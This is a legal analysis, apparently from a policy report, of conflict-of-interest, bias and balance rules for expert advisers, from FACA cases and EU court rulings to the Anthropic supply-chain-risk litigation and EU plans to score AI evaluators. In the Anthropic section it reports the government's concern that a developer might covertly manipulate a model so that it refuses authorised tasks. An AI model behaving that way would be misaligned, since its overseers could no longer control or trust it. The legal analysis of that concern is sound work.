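These rulings do not prevent an agency from excluding its own grant holders if it explains why, but they mean a strict conflict-of-interest rule can be unlawful. If a federal agency barred everyone who had received its AI safety grants from a committee, but let consultants to AI developers serve, an excluded professor could make much the same argument as the doctors. EU authorities face the opposite risk, because the court faulted the EMA in *Hopveus* for being too lenient.

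Replacing a committee is easier to defend than imposing a ban. In 2021 the Biden administration dismissed the members of two EPA committees and appointed new members. Two scientists sued, alleging that the EPA had purged the committees because the old members had hindered its climate policies. Judge Timothy Kelly ruled for the agency in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2022).

### The Climate Working Group

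Much of US climate regulation rested on the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In 2025, while the EPA was preparing to repeal the finding, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who question mainstream climate science to write a report as the Climate Working Group. Records that emerged later suggest that the group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The public learned of the group in July 2025, when the government released the report alongside the EPA's repeal proposal, which cited it 22 times.

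The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued that August. The Energy Department replied that FACA did not apply because the five had met only to "exchange facts or information" with officials, which federal rules exempt. Judge William Young (2025), in *Order*, rejected this on 17 September. The exemption is for loose, changing groups, such as a 1970s White House programme that invited new people every two weeks to exchange views. Wright had invited five particular people to produce one report, which recommended how the government should approach climate policy. The exemption did not cover them even though they had insisted on working without editorial control by the department.

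Young refused to order the immediate release of the group's records, although the public had only a few days left to comment on the EPA's proposal. The two organisations could still use the records in a lawsuit against the final decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Court Orders Trump Administration to Release Records of Secret Group* reports that in December the government stopped contesting the FACA claims against the Energy Department, and Young ordered it to hand over the records.

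In the final judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the department had violated FACA but considered the injury repaired because the government had disclosed the records, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The Energy Department said it was pleased that Young had not stopped it from using the report or keeping it online. The department had not contested the claims, so Young did not have to decide what a balanced group of climate scientists would look like. The case is therefore more useful for deciding which groups FACA covers than for judging whether a group is balanced.

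Young also dismissed the EPA from the case, finding "no persuasive evidence" that it had broken FACA. The EPA said it "did not engage at all" with the group, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, but the disclosed emails make its role look larger than that. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes one in which an Energy Department official told the group's five members that the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking.

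When the EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, it said in a footnote that it was not relying on the report for any part of the decision because of concerns that commenters had raised. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who led a detailed rebuttal, thought the EPA had dropped the report because it could not defend it in court. That is plausible, but the EPA also no longer needed it. The report had mainly supported an alternative, scientific argument in the proposed rule, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*, whereas the final rule rests on the argument that the EPA has no legal power to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. So the challengers discredited the report, as the cigarette makers had done with the menthol report, but did not stop the policy.

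### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members on 9 June 2025, saying that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, and named the first replacements two days later. The new committee voted to weaken recommendations, including those on COVID vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without involving the committee.

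The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups challenged these changes. Judge Brian Murphy ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 2026) that they were likely to win. Unlike the cigarette makers, the groups had standing, because ACIP's recommendations directly affect their work. By law, insurers must pay for the vaccines the committee recommends. Doctors also had to spend unpaid time discussing the new schedule with patients, though Murphy called it a close question whether this harm was serious enough to justify an order before trial.

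The medical groups said that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy looked at the members' expertise instead, so he did not need to classify their opinions. The committee's charter requires members who know about immunisation, vaccine research or vaccine safety. Even on the most generous reading, only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. In Murphy's view, a committee of non-experts cannot represent a fair balance of expert opinion, even if they are excellent doctors or scientists.

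Murphy also found the appointments unlawful on the separate ground that the government had abandoned its usual selection process without giving a reason. Under the committee's plan for balanced membership, selection used to take about two years and included an open call for candidates, checks for conflicts of interest and a review of each application. Kennedy chose the members in less than four months, with no public notice.

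Measuring expertise is more objective than sorting people into supporters and opponents of vaccines, but it can require judgments close to the scientific ones that courts usually leave to agencies. Murphy had to decide, for instance, whether two recent papers on vaccines made someone an expert, and thought they probably did not. He had little evidence because the government had relied on short biographies from the committee's website, and he accepted that fuller evidence might lead to a different conclusion.

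The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. The medical groups wanted Murphy to bar the committee from meeting, while the government wanted him to suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. The Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* reports that he suspended 13 appointments, every vote the new committee had taken and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He left two members in place because Kennedy had appointed them after the groups asked for the order. He did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed, so the committee had too few members to vote.

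The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Department of Justice complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". At the First Circuit's hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer said Kennedy was reluctant to appoint anyone else in case Murphy blocked them too. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron criticised Murphy for not explaining why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Barron's criticism concerned the remedy, so the finding that the committee was unbalanced may survive even if the suspension does not. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. At the time of the hearing, the committee had not met since Murphy's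 order.

### A committee of AI executives or AI critics

Suppose the Commerce Department sets up a committee to advise on which AI models are too dangerous to release, and gives 11 of the 12 seats to executives and investors from AI companies. A consumer group could compare it to the policing commission. The department would reply that nobody understands the models better than the people who build them. That may be true of members who are engineers, but an investor may know very little about testing, and some academics and security researchers know a lot. Under Murphy's approach, a judge would check each member's experience against the committee's charter.

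The consumer group would find it easier to sue for the committee's records than over its membership. A refusal to release records that FACA makes public is an injury in itself, as Young accepted in the climate case. To challenge the membership, the group would have to show how an unbalanced committee harms it. The medical groups could do this partly because ACIP's recommendations have legal effects, but an AI committee's recommendations might not have any.

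If the 11 seats went to people who had signed open letters calling for a halt to AI development, a developer could argue that only one point of view was represented. But if the committee's job is to judge whether tests show that a model is dangerous, the members' skill in testing matters as well as their opinions on policy. The developer would have a weak case if most of the 11 had spent years testing models, and a much better one if most were campaigners with no technical background. It could not insist on a seat for itself, because FACA does not give every affected company one.

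The developer might also find an email in which an official asks for members who will recommend a ban. This would support a claim of inappropriate influence, but there is little guidance on how much influence is too much. Murphy did not address that question because the finding about the committee's balance was enough, and the government conceded the climate case.

If a law required the committee's advice before the department could restrict a model, a successful challenge that suspended the members might block new restrictions for months. A developer would welcome the delay, but a consumer group that had sued over a committee full of executives might regret it.

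The department could reduce the risk by inviting applications publicly and recording why it chose each member. In December 2025, federal rules stopped requiring agencies to write a membership plan like the one Murphy relied on. Without a plan, a challenger would have less to measure the committee against, but the department would also have less evidence that it had considered balance.

### Government staff and contractors who test models

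FACA does not cover groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. If five engineers at a federal testing institute examine a model and report to their director, a developer cannot use FACA to object that they met in private or all held the same opinion. The institute could not extend this exemption to outside researchers by giving them temporary federal jobs, but it could let them attend and comment. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee unless they have a vote or a veto.

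FACA usually does not cover contractors either. In the 1990s the EPA paid a consulting firm to assemble a panel of scientists to review the agency's work on the cancer risk of benzene. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FACA did not apply, because the firm had set up the panel and the EPA did not manage or control it. An AI testing company that uses its own staff to measure whether a model can write malicious software would be even less like an advisory committee.

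No court appears to have applied these rulings to AI testers. The climate case suggests that FACA would probably apply if an official personally picked five researchers from different universities and asked them for a joint report on whether to restrict a model, even if the official called the work a technical evaluation. The researchers' freedom to write what they liked would make little difference. The agency would be safer asking only for test results, but a report that also suggests what the government should do starts to look like advice.

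FACA also exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's advisory committees, and those of the Director of National Intelligence if the director decides that national security prevents them from complying. If the director set up a group to study whether an AI model could help someone attack a power grid, that group might well qualify for the exemption.

Testers not covered by FACA can still have conflicts of interest, and the ethics rules from the menthol case still apply to those who are federal employees. But a developer challenging their work could not rely on FACA's requirements for balance and open records. It would have to request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold many internal discussions.

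## The US supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was about the decision-maker's motive, reasons and procedure. No expert panel had advised on the decision, and the case did not depend on any adviser's ties to a rival. It still shows how US courts treat an AI developer that contests a risk label. One court struck down the designation under one statute, but another upheld it under a different one.

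### How a contract dispute became a risk label

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

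In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Both sides aired the disagreement in public. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

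Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media about an hour later, adding that no company that does business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The supporting documents came after the announcement. On Monday 2 March, one business day later, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

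### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Secretary must first consult officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain that determination to Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Lin in California.

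The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the supplier need not be an adversary. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can delay the notice if the matter is urgent and national security is at stake. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March.

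### What each side argued

The government argued that it could not trust a supplier that wanted a say in how the military used its product. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. In Lin's court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

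This is the better argument, because a developer decides what it trains its model to refuse and testers cannot try every situation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

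Anthropic replied that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version first. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

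### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first claim was that the measures violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from retaliating for speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway.

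Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his post, and the memo said the risk had grown because of the company's conduct in the press. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin disagreed, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing concern. She also cited an email of 4 March in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government thought the continuing talks showed that the dispute was about the contract rather than speech. The email alone could support either reading, but the posts and the memo are much harder to reconcile with the government's account.

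Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process. The label damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts, so the government had to warn the company and hear its response first unless the matter was urgent. The main concern in the memo rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if warned. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon had to give such a warning before labelling the technology company Hesai a "Chinese military company".

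The designation also violated the statute. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Neither the Pentagon's records nor its letters to Congress discussed less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael rather than the Under Secretary for Intelligence. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin answered that completely failing to follow a required procedure is not harmless if its effect is at all uncertain.

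Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary because the stated reasons seemed a pretext. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that an official may favour an outcome in advance. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas the Pentagon produced its justification in two business days and changed it during the lawsuit.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had no power to order the government-wide ban, because it had not adequately supported that claim. Lin also ruled against it on some claims about agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps. She entered final judgment and cancelled the designation the same day, according to lawyers Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude by ordinary, lawful means.

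### Why it lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. On 25 September, the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

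Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, both judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and found that he had not exceeded any limit in the 2018 Act or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

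The courts disagreed partly because the two statutes are worded differently. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse certain missions might be manipulating a product without being an adversary. But the courts also reached opposite constitutional conclusions about much the same events. Lin asked whether the government had evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while the majority asked whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, a much easier test to meet. The industry association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves other contractors uncertain.

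On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. Lin's ruling still matters for the rest of Anthropic's business because it also covers the ban at other agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company.

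### When US law treats an official as biased

Anthropic won in California without proving that Hegseth was biased under the standard US courts apply to people who decide individual cases. That standard is usually difficult to meet. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. The doctor objected that the same people could not be both investigators and judges. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected his argument. It presumes that such officials are honest, so a challenger must show that the risk of actual bias is too high to tolerate.

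The US test for bias is harder to meet than the EU test. In *August Wolff*, the German regulator's earlier refusal and the pending lawsuit were enough to create a legitimate doubt about its employee's impartiality. Under *Withrow*, a challenger would have to show more than that officials had formed a view while investigating.

In *Withrow*, the Supreme Court named two situations in which the risk of bias is usually too high. One is when a party to the case has personally abused or criticised the decision-maker. Lin did not rely on *Withrow*, however, and Anthropic's criticism of a department's policy is milder than abuse of a judge. If any criticism were enough, a company could disqualify an official by insulting them.

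The other situation is a financial interest in the outcome. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a board of independent optometrists in Alabama wanted to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for companies. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the board could not hear the cases, because its members might gain the companies' customers. An official who decided whether a company could sell its AI model while owning part of a competitor would be in much the same position.

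Challengers face an even higher threshold when an agency makes a general rule, because rulemaking involves policy and officials may have opinions about policy. In the late 1970s, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission criticised television advertising aimed at children in speeches and letters, and the commission then proposed to restrict it. Advertisers tried to have him removed from the proceeding, but in 1979 the D.C. Circuit refused because they had not shown by clear and convincing evidence that he had "an unalterably closed mind" on critical questions.

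A speech can more easily disqualify an official from deciding an individual case than from making rules. The same court held in 1970 that an earlier chairman should not have taken part in a case about a finishing school, because he had given a speech that seemed to refer to it while it was pending. The test was whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had to some extent judged the case in advance, which is close to the English test for apparent bias. An official who has called advanced AI reckless could therefore probably help write rules for all developers, but one who announced that a particular developer's new model was illegal could be challenged for then judging that developer's case.

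Developers who cannot prove bias can still challenge the agency's reasons for its decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision if the agency relied on the wrong factors, ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The challenger has the burden of proof, and judges normally look only at the agency's own records. Lin considered Michael's email because those records already contained significant evidence of pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court did not have to find that anyone was biased to reject the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the records showed that the explanation was contrived.

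Suppose the official who decides on A's model did paid work for B until last year. In an EU court, A would only need to show that the tie raises a legitimate doubt about the official's impartiality. In a US court, A would have a strong case if the official still stood to gain from B's success. If B owed the official nothing more, A would have to overcome the presumption of honesty, and would probably do better looking for gaps in the official's reasoning.

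### If experts had advised the Pentagon

Lack of notice would be the most useful of the grounds that succeeded in California for challenging a designation based on expert advice. A developer that sees the experts' assessment before the decision can correct mistakes and, if it learns the experts' names, object to their ties. But the *Hesai* ruling requires the government to disclose only unclassified material, which may not include the names. Winning on this ground may also leave the designation in place. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's label back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, because only the procedure was flawed. An EU court would normally annul such a decision.

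The closest the case came to a conflict of interest was that Michael assessed the risk from a company he was negotiating with. Lin treated this as a breach of the Pentagon's rules, which gave the task to someone else, and did not decide whether Michael's double role made him biased. A similar argument led to the annulment of the refusal of Hopveus, where the EMA had consulted a different group from the one specified in its guidelines. The argument would be easy to use against other AI risk decisions. If the rules require a federal testing institute to assess a model and the agency asks its own purchasing office instead, the developer can show the breach just by comparing the rules with the report.

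Retaliation and pretext would have been harder to prove if independent experts had warned about Claude in January, because the government could have argued much more convincingly that it would have acted without any public quarrel. Experts would not help an agency much if it hired them after announcing the result and they reported two days later. In that case, a developer could use an expert's tie to a rival as further evidence that the agency wanted a particular answer.

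The D.C. Circuit majority accepted reasons that came largely from Michael's memo, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A court willing to rely on Anthropic's opponent in a negotiation is unlikely to overturn a national security decision because one adviser once consulted for a competitor, unless the adviser's role broke a specific rule.

### What a new AI law could change

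Three proposals before Congress in late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would regulate advanced AI. None is law, so developers cannot yet rely on them. If Congress passes one, its clauses on evaluators' conflicts of interest, notice, hearings and judicial review will matter a good deal, because the general rules leave gaps on issues a statute doesn't address.

Unlike a federal employee, a private testing company may be bound only by its contract. A clause requiring every evaluator to declare recent work for developers would give a challenger a specific rule to enforce. The cigarette makers had no such rule for members' work for drug companies. The Constitution may require notice, as in *Hesai*, but a statute could specify what the notice must contain, including who tested the model. The Administrative Procedure Act guarantees a trial-like hearing only if another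 law requires a decision on the record after a hearing. Without such a hearing, a developer may never get to question an evaluator.

Congress can also choose the court and the deadline for a challenge. The 2018 Act gave Anthropic 60 days, whereas the usual limit for suing a federal agency is six years. A challenge based on an expert's tie discovered after three months would miss the first deadline but not the second. Congress could also try to exclude judicial review, as section 3252 does in some circumstances. According to an analysis in Lawfare, constitutional claims survive such a clause unless Congress clearly intends to block them. This exception would protect a developer that the government had punished for its opinions, but would do little for one whose only complaint was that an evaluator had broken an ethics rule.

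## Banco Popular's valuer and the outside evaluators of AI models

Regulators sometimes buy advice from private firms. In 2017, when the Spanish bank Banco Popular was failing, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, hired the consultancy Deloitte to value it. The Board then relied on Deloitte again for a related assessment, although the firm also had ties to the bank's buyer. Former shareholders and creditors argued in court that Deloitte was not independent, and lost. Their cases are a useful precedent for AI because companies that test models also tend to have several clients and may test the same model more than once.

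### One firm, two valuations

On 7 June 2017 the Board put Banco Popular into resolution, a procedure that keeps a failing bank's essential services running without taxpayers' money. It cancelled the bank's shares, wiped out some of its bonds and turned others into new shares, which Banco Santander bought for one euro. Under EU law, people who lose money this way must not end up worse off than they would have in ordinary insolvency proceedings. If they do, a fund that banks pay into can compensate them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Resolution of Banco Popular*, 2023).

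The Board therefore needed an estimate of what would have happened if the bank had been liquidated instead. On 23 May 2017 it had hired Deloitte, one of six consultancies with which it had a framework contract. Deloitte was to value the bank before a possible resolution and afterwards compare the resolution with a liquidation. It delivered its first report on 6 June, the day before the resolution. The report estimated what the bank was worth in a sale and included a rough simulation of a liquidation. The full comparison followed in June 2018. It covered liquidations lasting 18 months, three years and seven years, each with a better and a worse outcome. In all six scenarios, the shareholders and creditors concerned would have received nothing. The Board invited them to comment, had Deloitte respond, and refused compensation in March 2020.

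Lawyers for former bondholders had already criticised the choice of Deloitte, and the Board had denied a conflict of interest, according to Risk.net's *SRB denies conflict of interest claim on Banco Popular*. Seven lawsuits followed the refusal. The General Court dismissed one early on and the other six on 22 November 2023. Nobody appealed against the November rulings, according to the Single Resolution Board's *Final annual accounts 2025* (2026), so the Court of Justice never reviewed their findings on independence.

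### What the law requires of a valuer

*Molina Fernández v SRB*, a case brought by one shareholder, contains the most detailed account of the dispute over Deloitte. The General Court (Tribunal General de la Unión Europea, 2023) decided the case, which was conducted in Spanish.

Under the EU regulation on bank resolution, a valuer must be independent of the failing bank and of all public authorities, including the Board. To be independent under a 2016 Commission regulation, the valuer must have the skills and resources to do the work without relying unduly on the bank or the authorities, be legally separate from them, and have no material interests in common or in conflict with theirs. An interest is material if it could influence the valuer's judgement or could reasonably be perceived to do so, which is close to the test for objective impartiality.

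To assess the valuer's independence, the Board must look at the valuer's past services to the bank and to people such as its managers, main owners and major creditors, and especially at how those services relate to the valuation. It must also consider investments, personal relationships and whether a firm keeps the valuation team sufficiently apart from its other staff. The regulation names several threats to independence, including self-review, which means having to check one's own earlier work.

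### Why the earlier valuation did not disqualify Deloitte

The shareholder argued that Deloitte had a reputation to protect. The firm had estimated in 2017 that the shareholders and creditors would get nothing in a liquidation, and a different estimate in 2018 would have meant correcting itself in public. She did not dispute Deloitte's skills or its legal separation from the bank.

The General Court accepted that, in principle, an outsider might doubt the objectivity of a valuer who had already taken part in the process, but it found that the facts of this case removed the doubt. The 2018 report did not use the earlier estimate of the bank's sale value, so only the two liquidation exercises overlapped. In the first of these, Deloitte had warned that it lacked time and information, that its figures were only indicative and that it would refine them when it had better data, so it could later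 change them with little embarrassment.

In 2017 Deloitte estimated that a three-year liquidation would raise between €116.5 billion and €120.9 billion from Banco Popular's assets. In 2018 it lowered that range by about 16%, to between €97.6 billion and €101.5 billion. The first simulation relied mainly on data from the end of March 2017, while the second used data up to the eve of the resolution. The judges concluded that Deloitte had not simply confirmed its earlier work, and that reaching the same conclusion twice did not prove it had felt bound by the first.

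The new figures are weaker evidence of an open mind than the judges suggested. Lower proceeds would have left even less for the creditors, so the revision strengthened Deloitte's original conclusion. A large upward revision would have been more persuasive. The judges also pointed out that the law required any valuer to assume a liquidation, but another firm might still have made different assumptions about, say, the price of the bank's bad loans. The hedging and the new data are better reasons for the ruling and are easier to check in other cases.

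The Court noted that the shareholder had no concrete evidence that Deloitte lacked objectivity. Four months later, the Court of Justice held in *Hopveus* that a company does not need evidence of how a conflicted expert behaved. But it also distinguished an expert's outside activities from the position of judges who hear a second round of the same dispute. Self-review resembles the judges' position more than a consultancy contract with a rival, so EU courts may well continue to treat it more leniently.

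### Why its ties to Santander did not matter

According to the shareholder, Deloitte had audited Santander's accounts for 25 years, until 2016. After the resolution, Santander paid the firm to help integrate Banco Popular and manage claims from the bank's former investors. The shareholder thought that nobody who worked for the buyer on disputes about the resolution could assess its effects independently.

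The General Court answered that nobody knew who the buyer would be when the Board hired Deloitte, and that the audits had ended by then. The valuation concerned Banco Popular's assets, not Santander's. Deloitte had declared that its work on claims involved only collecting information and writing regular progress reports, not giving legal advice or calculating payments. The judges relied heavily on Deloitte's own account, but the shareholder had not explained how the claims work could have influenced the valuation.

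The Board had also repeatedly asked Deloitte to confirm its independence. Deloitte did so during the tender, on the day of its appointment, and again in 2017 and 2019 when new people joined the team. In December 2019, after shareholders and creditors had complained about Santander, the Board obtained another declaration, which covered Deloitte's services to Santander.

The judges saw no legitimate doubt about Deloitte's impartiality because its valuation could not help or harm Santander. If Deloitte had found that the creditors were worse off, the fund would have paid them, and Santander would have owed nothing and kept the bank.

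The Court went too far in saying that the shareholder would have to establish that Deloitte intended to favour Santander. Intention is a matter of subjective impartiality, and requiring proof of it is hard to reconcile with *August Wolff*, which the Court itself cited, or with *Hopveus*. An authority that relied on this requirement today would be taking a risk. The Court's reasoning about who could gain from the valuation does not depend on it.

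Some other claimants said the Board had in effect let Deloitte decide. According to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court rejected this because the law reserves the technical work for an independent valuer and the Board had checked whether the valuation was still sound after the comments. The Commission would need to be able to show the same if it based an order on an AI evaluator's report. A decision that merely copied the report's conclusions would be easier to challenge.

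### Who hires the evaluator of an AI model

An external evaluator of an AI model can work for the model's developer or for the European Commission. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce those risks, and they can hire an evaluator to help. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators a role in this work. The Commission can appoint an evaluator to test a model when it enforces the AI Act.

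An evaluator paid by the developer may be too lenient because it wants to be hired again. An evaluator appointed by the Commission may be too lenient with a former client or too harsh on that client's competitor. The duty of impartiality in the EU's Charter binds the Commission and extends to the experts it consults, but it does not bind a company that chooses its own tester.

A developer could hardly argue in court that a tester it had picked was biased against it. But it could challenge a Commission decision that penalised it because its tester was not independent enough. The dispute would then be about whether the Commission had its facts right and gave proper reasons.

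### The AI Office's plan to score evaluators

The code of practice does not settle how independent an evaluator must be. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the requirements that evaluators should meet under the code. The AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July and published a report on 21 October.

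The Office wants to score evaluators on both their qualifications and their independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Qualified evaluators should know the relevant field of risk and be able to test for it. Someone assessing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, for instance, would need to understand biology as well as AI. Independent evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The developer would have managerial influence if one of its executives sat on the evaluator's board, financial influence if it provided most of the evaluator's income, and operational influence if it decided which tests the evaluator could run.

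Participants gave positive feedback overall but raised some concerns, which the Office answered at the workshop and in the report. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. Some disagreement about money was to be expected, because a strict limit on income from developers would exclude experienced evaluators in a field with few other paying customers, while a generous limit would admit firms that could not afford to lose a client.

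The Office would be unwise to add scores for skill and independence together. An evaluator with nine points out of ten for skill and two for independence would be only one point behind another with six for each. One more point for skill would make them equal, and doing well on two more criteria would put the first evaluator ahead. A minimum score for independence would fit *Hopveus* better than an average, because a shortage of experts did not excuse weak safeguards in that case.

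The scores would also miss the conflict a developer is likely to complain about, because they are meant to detect evaluators who depend on the company they test, not on its rivals. An evaluator could be free of company A's influence and still work mainly for its rival, company B. If the Commission wanted to appoint that evaluator to test A's model, a high score would not resolve A's objection.

The organisations at the workshop also have an interest in the criteria. The Office selected them partly for their experience in evaluating models, so it may later score many of them. A small evaluator with a low score could complain that its competitors helped set the standard. The Office could fairly reply that it invited applications publicly, made the proposal itself and published a report on the discussion.

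If the Office announced that it would accept only evaluators above a certain score, it would probably have to follow that rule, as the EMA had to follow its guidelines on advisory groups. For now it has avoided committing itself by describing the report as its current views, which may change as the field develops.

### How evaluators depend on developers

The case for outside testing rests largely on independence. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) calls outside testing indispensable because it brings independence, different methods and credibility. But outside evaluators usually need something from the developer, even if it isn't money.

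METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. It discloses that it has accepted free access to their models and free computing credits. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR also disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication, because the company had shared sensitive information. Some of METR's conclusions relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR could not fully check. METR's founder also used to work at OpenAI. None of this shows that METR's findings were biased, and readers can take these ties into account because METR made them public.

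The AI developer OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

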